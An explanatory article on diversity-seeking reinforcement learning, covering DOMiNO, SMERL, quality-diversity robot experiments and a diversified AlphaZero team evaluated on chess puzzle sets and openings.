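λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard way to turn a constraint into part of an objective. The function σ(λ) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ)) converts it to a weight between 0 and 1. λ rises when a policy earns less than αv*, so the extrinsic reward counts for more, and falls when the policy earns more than αv*, so diversity counts for more. One sentence in the 2021 paper states the reverse, but the paper's formulas agree with this account. The 2021 method also adds a small term that keeps the weight from sticking near 0 or 1, for example early in training, when a policy may fail the constraint for a long time.

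A simpler approach is to fix the weights in advance. In the two-room world, suppose the set contains only ψ = (1, 0), so the diversity reward is −1 in the first room and 0 in the second. If the extrinsic reward has weight c and the diversity reward has weight 1 − c, a step in the first room earns 2c − 1 and a step in the second earns 0.5c. When c is above 2/3, the best policy stays in the first room, copying the existing one. When c is below 2/3, it stays in the second room and earns only half the best extrinsic value. At c = 2/3, every policy earns the same combined reward, so the policy that spends 80% of its time in the first room has no advantage over the others.

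Zahavy and colleagues call it the "scalarization fallacy" to think that one could find the right multiplier, fix it and solve the resulting ordinary problem. The multiplier has to be adjusted continually as the policy changes. In the example, it would raise the weight above 2/3 whenever the policy spent too little time in the first room and lower it again afterward. The researchers also found that the diversity reward often unavoidably conflicted directly with the task. A fixed weighting might then swing between the two goals, while their method would fall back on good policies that are not diverse.

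SMERL, from Kumar, Kumar and colleagues' *One Solution is Not All You Need* (2020), is a compromise between these approaches. It always gives the policy its full extrinsic reward and adds a DIAYN-style diversity bonus only while the policy's return is within a set margin of the best. Kumar and colleagues estimate the best return by first training an ordinary agent on the task. On a small two-dimensional map, six SMERL policies took distinct paths to a goal, while a standard agent's paths were nearly all straight.

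The designer still sets the size of SMERL's bonus by hand. With the same diversity reward as above and a bonus weight of 0.4, a step in the first room gives a reward of 0.6 and a step in the second gives 0.5, so the policy never leaves the first room. With a weight of 0.6, the second room gives more reward until the policy's return drops below the threshold. The bonus then disappears, and the first room gives more reward again. DOMiNO's multiplier changes gradually, and the designer doesn't have to choose a bonus size, but does have to choose α and how fast the multiplier adapts.

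### Controlling quality and diversity on a real robot

Cheng and colleagues tested how well α and ℓ₀ control the result on Solo12, a four-legged robot with twelve joints. The robot had six seconds to reach a target, often with a box in the way. Their extension of DOMiNO splits the extrinsic reward into three groups, each with its own α: reaching the target, smooth and safe movement, and style, such as facing the target. A single α would let a policy make up for unsafe movement by doing better elsewhere. The weight on diversity depends on whichever constraint currently needs the most weight, so a policy that violates any constraint has less freedom to be different.

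In simulation with thresholds of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, a small ℓ₀ made every policy take the shortest route, jumping onto the box and down the other side. With a large ℓ₀, some policies went around it. The researchers then varied each threshold among 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and ℓ₀ among 10, 20, 30 and 40. Looser thresholds allowed more diversity, and adjusting the thresholds and ℓ₀ generally gave good control. The three groups were not independent, since enforcing the first two constraints pushed the style score well above its threshold. The safety group was also harder to hold at a chosen level.

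The trained policies also worked on the physical robot, which jumped onto a box 18 centimeters high or went around it to the left or right. The researchers used the purely repulsive reward for this test, so the results do not show whether ℓ₀ controls diversity outside simulation.

The choice of features matters as much as these settings because it determines what counts as different. When the features described the robot's direction of movement, the policies varied in their routes and orientation. The researchers included joint angles in the features to get different leg postures. A difference that the features leave out adds no diversity reward, so in the two-room world DOMiNO would not distinguish frequent room changes from rare ones.

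### Behaviors that training never discovers

The diversity reward can only separate policies once they have found different things to do. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, tested this with two simulated robot tasks. They trained ten policies to move a rod through a field of cylinders without touching them, and four to push a cube as far as possible from the center of a table. Their version of DOMiNO measured diversity directly on the robot's observations, so errors in learned successor features could not explain a poor result.

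DOMiNO solved the cylinder task, but its ten policies used only a few routes. In the cube task it found several distinct behaviors, though some policies overlapped. Adding random noise to the actions, a common way to make an agent explore, only partly helped. Braun and colleagues attribute the problem to the random starting policies, which rarely cover enough of the task, so diversity improves only locally. One would expect this kind of failure when maximizing a non-convex objective, though poor exploration could cause it under any objective.

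Their solution is to search for varied movements before training any policies. An evolutionary algorithm adjusts whole trajectories, keeping them different and near-optimal, and DOMiNO-style training then starts from the resulting data. The trained policies found almost all the routes between the cylinders and pushed the cube in four different directions. Across five random seeds, the approach produced the most diverse policies, although task returns varied widely.

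Braun and colleagues also checked whether the varied starting data made the diversity reward unnecessary. When they trained on the same data for task reward alone, the policies became less diverse and scored slightly better on the cube task. The constraint permits a small loss like this in exchange for diversity, as long as each policy's extrinsic value stays above αv*.

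## Whether diversity makes agents more robust: tests in control and chess

Giving up a little reward for diversity makes sense if the set of policies performs better when something changes. Zahavy and colleagues tested this in the DOMiNO paper by training policies for a simulated two-legged walker, then altering its body or the physics around it.

### Ten policies for a damaged walker

The researchers trained ten policies at α = 0.9 for standing and ten for walking, all in the normal environment. They then applied five kinds of perturbation at increasing strength. Four came from a published suite of changes to simulated bodies and their dynamics. The fifth imitated motor failure by disabling two of the walker's joints for a fixed time every 50 steps.

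The researchers ran each policy ten times in the changed environment, picked the best one and ran it 40 more times to get its score. The agent could not choose a policy by computing ψ · w, because the successor features from training no longer described what each policy would do. The reward was the same as before, but a policy that walks well on a healthy body may fall over on a damaged one. The researchers repeated the procedure with 20 training seeds and compared the results with those of a single policy trained only on the task reward, which was almost optimal in the normal environment.

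Under small perturbations, DOMiNO did about as well as the single policy. Under large ones, it earned 1.5 to 2 times as much. But if a perturbation cut the single policy's return from 900 to 100, DOMiNO could earn twice as much and still fail with a return of 200. The paper's appendix therefore also gives absolute returns. Every method's return fell as the perturbations grew, but DOMiNO's fell more slowly.

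To check whether picking the best of ten policies after 100 trial runs was an advantage in itself, the researchers trained ten policies on the task reward alone and gave them the same trials. These did no better than the single policy, apparently because all ten had learned the same behavior. The gain therefore came from the differences between DOMiNO's policies.

A hundred trial runs would be a lot for a damaged robot. In a further test, about 30 runs, three per policy, were enough for the diverse set to beat the single policy, and the benefit of extra runs leveled off early.

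The diversity reward seems to matter more here than DOMiNO's way of balancing it against the task. The researchers also tested SMERL's switching rule and a fixed weighting, using DOMiNO's diversity reward in both. They chose each method's settings from its results in the normal environment, and DOMiNO did best. But when they tried more settings, SMERL with a bonus weight of 1 instead of 0.5 did about as well as DOMiNO. The fixed weighting did worse than both at many settings.

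Results were weaker on a second simulated body, BipedalWalker, which learned to walk on flat ground. When the researchers rescaled parts of its legs by up to 35%, performance declined gradually, and less with DOMiNO. Stumps, pits and stairs caused a sharper drop. Diversity helped somewhat with stumps and pits but made no clear difference on stairs, perhaps because none of the gaits learned on flat ground was much use for climbing.

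None of these tests changed the reward, so they do not show how a DOMiNO set would perform under the unknown rewards of the worst-case paper. They also assume that the agent gets a correct score after every trial run. If the damage had affected the score as well as the legs, the agent could have picked a bad policy that scored high. No policy kept learning during the trials, so the results do not show whether 100 runs of further training would have helped the single policy just as much.

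### Asking for a particular behavior

DOMiNO's policies end up wherever the diversity reward pushes them, and the designer cannot request a particular one. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, a 2024 method from Imperial College London, lets the designer do so. The agent receives a target z for its average features and learns a single policy that takes z as an input. For every z, the problem is

maximize return, subject to ‖average features − z‖ ≤ δ

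where δ is the largest acceptable miss. Suppose the features record which of a robot's two feet is touching the ground. The target z = (0.1, 0.6) then asks for a gait with the first foot on the ground 10% of the time and the second 60%. Among the gaits that fit, the agent looks for the one that earns the most reward, for example by moving forward quickly without wasting energy.

The agent learns to predict both its return V and its successor features ψ, and trains its policy to maximize

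(1 − λ)V − λ‖(1 − γ)ψ − z‖

The multiplier λ rises when the agent misses its target by more than δ and falls otherwise. It enforces the requested behavior, whereas DOMiNO's multiplier enforces a minimum return, which the newer method doesn't have. In the two-room world where steps earn 1 and 0.5, DOMiNO at α = 0.9 would always spend at least 80% of its time in the first room. The newer method would also learn to spend just 10% of its time there, z = (0.1, 0.9), which earns only 0.55 per step on average. In one experiment, a four-legged agent learned to run backward on request although the task rewarded running forward.

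The paper's introduction reports that its method achieved 15% more diverse behaviors and 38% higher performance than other methods. That comparison measured how closely each method could match a requested behavior, and it did not include DOMiNO. The researchers compared their method with DOMiNO on five changed tasks, with mixed results.

A version of the new method that learns a model of its environment jumped higher hurdles than any competing method. The basic version beat DOMiNO when the ground friction changed, and again when a higher-level policy had to steer a body around a wall. When gravity changed, DOMiNO did slightly better than the version with the model, and the basic version did not seem to adapt at all. With one knee completely disabled, the basic version still got a return of over 5,000, but PPGA, an evolutionary method, did better.

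The choice of features probably helped. For the hurdles, the researchers used the height of the lower foot, which is what an agent needs to vary to jump. A designer who did not know what would go wrong might have chosen something else. The researchers also tried all of each method's behaviors before picking the best, which favors a method that can produce a continuous range of them.

### Ten chess players in one network

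AlphaZero learns chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. Before each move, a tree search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, one per simulation. For *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy and colleagues turned AlphaZero into a team of ten players called AZ_db by giving the network an extra input, a label that identifies the player. The players share all the network's weights, and the label makes them play differently. In training, the team played as many games in total as a single AlphaZero.

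The features are the locations of the pieces and the right to castle, so a player's ψ records how often each piece stands on each square. Player 0 trains only to win. The other nine also receive DOMiNO's Van der Waals reward, which encourages them to put their pieces on different squares. The weight between winning and diversity is fixed, without DOMiNO's constraint that keeps every policy near-optimal.

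The players developed different styles. One often placed a bishop on the long diagonal, and another castled late and sometimes on the queenside. Across 3,233 opening positions, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each used 400 simulations, as in training. With 100,000 simulations, the average fell to 1.65. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that strong play may leave less room for variety, or that the diversity may be tuned to the 400-simulation games that produced it.

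Every player searches the puzzle position, and the program then selects one player's answer. One option is to select the player with the highest estimate of its own chances, which the researchers liken to generalized policy improvement. They prefer a rule that considers all the players whose estimates are within a small margin of the highest and selects the one with the lowest estimate, to guard against overestimation. They also counted the puzzles that at least one player solved, which is the most that any selection rule could solve.

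### Results on five sets of puzzles

The researchers used 1,088 questions from the Strategic Test Suite, 560 hard puzzles from the website Lichess, and 200 puzzles that computer-chess enthusiasts had collected on Talkchess. They also assembled a Challenge set of 15 multi-step puzzles and a Penrose set of 53 positions. The Penrose set includes two positions by the physicist Roger Penrose, variations on them, and blocked positions where neither side can make progress. The program had to judge whether each Penrose position was a win, a draw or a loss.

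These are the scores, in percent, with 100 million simulations per search:

| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Selected player | At least one player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Test Suite | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 99.4 |
| Lichess | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 |
| Hard Talkchess | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 |
| Challenge | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 |
| Penrose | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |

Selecting a player helped most on the Talkchess puzzles, where it added nine points to player 0's score. It added nothing on the Challenge and Penrose sets, so the whole improvement over AlphaZero there came from player 0. The 12-point gain on the Challenge set amounts to about two puzzles because the set is so small.

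With 1 million simulations, the Penrose gain almost disappeared (41.5% against AlphaZero's 40.9%), and AlphaZero did better on the Challenge set (28.9% against 17.8%). The Lichess and Talkchess gains were larger than before. The researchers had the resources to train only one copy of each system at full scale, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

Stockfish 15, a leading conventional engine, scored higher than the selected player on all five sets. Zahavy and colleagues included it to show how hard the puzzles were and did not claim to have built the strongest engine.

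Quanta Magazine reported that AlphaZero solved less than 4% of the Penrose puzzles and that the diversified version solved more than half. The first figure comes from a smaller AlphaZero with less training, which the researchers used for quick experiments. At full scale, AlphaZero solved 45% and the diversified version solved 50%.

### Why the puzzles are hard for AlphaZero

An experiment with the smaller AlphaZero also helped to explain the failures. The researchers started half its training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. Its score rose from 4% to 96% on the Penrose set and from 12% to 76% on the Challenge set. Trial and error was enough to solve most of the puzzles once the program had practiced from their positions, although Penrose has argued that human creativity is not entirely algorithmic.

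That practice helped mainly on positions similar to the ones the program had trained on. When the researchers trained it on some variations of each Penrose position and tested it on others, it solved 88%. When they held back one of the two original positions and all its variations, it solved only 12% of the held-back positions.

Zahavy drew a similar lesson in the Quanta interview, saying that controlling which games a system sees largely controls how it will generalize. Players with different styles reach different positions, so an odd position is less likely to be new to all of them. Allison Liemhetcharat, a computer scientist at DoorDash who was not part of the project, agreed that a group is more likely to include an agent with the right training. But she doubted that diversity would completely solve the problem of generalization.

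### Different players or just more attempts

A team of ten players searches each puzzle ten times, while AlphaZero searches it once. To separate the effect of diversity from that of extra searches, Zahavy and colleagues tested the smaller, five-player version of the system on Lichess puzzles. They compared giving one search to each of several players with giving player 0 several searches with different random seeds. The diverse team solved more puzzles at every team size and every number of simulations, whether a selection rule chose the team's answer or a puzzle counted as solved when any player solved it.

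Extra search alone does not seem to explain the Lichess result at full scale either. The selected player solved 94.3% of the puzzles with 1 million simulations for each of the ten players, or 10 million in total, whereas AlphaZero needed 100 million to reach 93.7%.

The comparison with player 0 doesn't show whether the diversity reward is necessary. Repeated searches by one player differ only in how they break ties, so they are likely to give similar answers. Separately trained AlphaZeros differ more, and a team of three of them also solved more puzzles than one. Three copies of AZ_db did considerably better than that team, but they had fifteen players in total. The practical argument for AZ_db is that a single training run produces the whole team, whereas training three AlphaZeros takes three times as much computation as training one.

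Using the team still takes a lot of computation, because every player has to search before the program can select one. The researchers tried picking a player before searching, based on the network's initial output for the position, but this did no better than always using player 0. Switching between players during a single search didn't work well either.

### Choosing a player for each opening

Zahavy and colleagues also played the team against AlphaZero from 74 opening positions. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler had chosen these openings to give one side a large advantage, so that fewer games would end in draws. Each program used 400 simulations per move, which took about a tenth of a second, and the researchers averaged the results over 500 random seeds.

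Player 0 was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, and the other nine were 21 to 29 points stronger. The researchers think the players improved during training by seeing more varied games and by playing one another. Selecting a player for each opening added about 20 points, for a total lead of 50, equivalent to scoring about 57% of the available points. With three other selection rules, the total lead was only 40 or 41 points.

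Different players were best in different openings. Player 0 did well in one line of the Benoni Defense but was weak compared with its teammates in the Blumenfeld Gambit. The program chose a player for each game using the results of the other 499 seeds, played from the same opening against the same AlphaZero. Like the walker's trial runs, this only works if the agent can try out its policies in the situation it will face. Past results might not show which player would do best against a new opponent.

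### Keeping variety when a model composes puzzles

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) examines variety in a model that composes chess puzzles. The model learned from Lichess puzzles and was then trained with reinforcement learning. At first, its output lost variety and included unrealistic positions, even though the training objective had a term to encourage randomness.

The researchers then added filters for diversity. With these filters, the puzzles became more varied during training and ended up more varied than those the model produced before reinforcement learning. They also became more counterintuitive. The share of puzzles that were both counterintuitive and had a unique solution was similar to or slightly higher than the share among Lichess puzzles.
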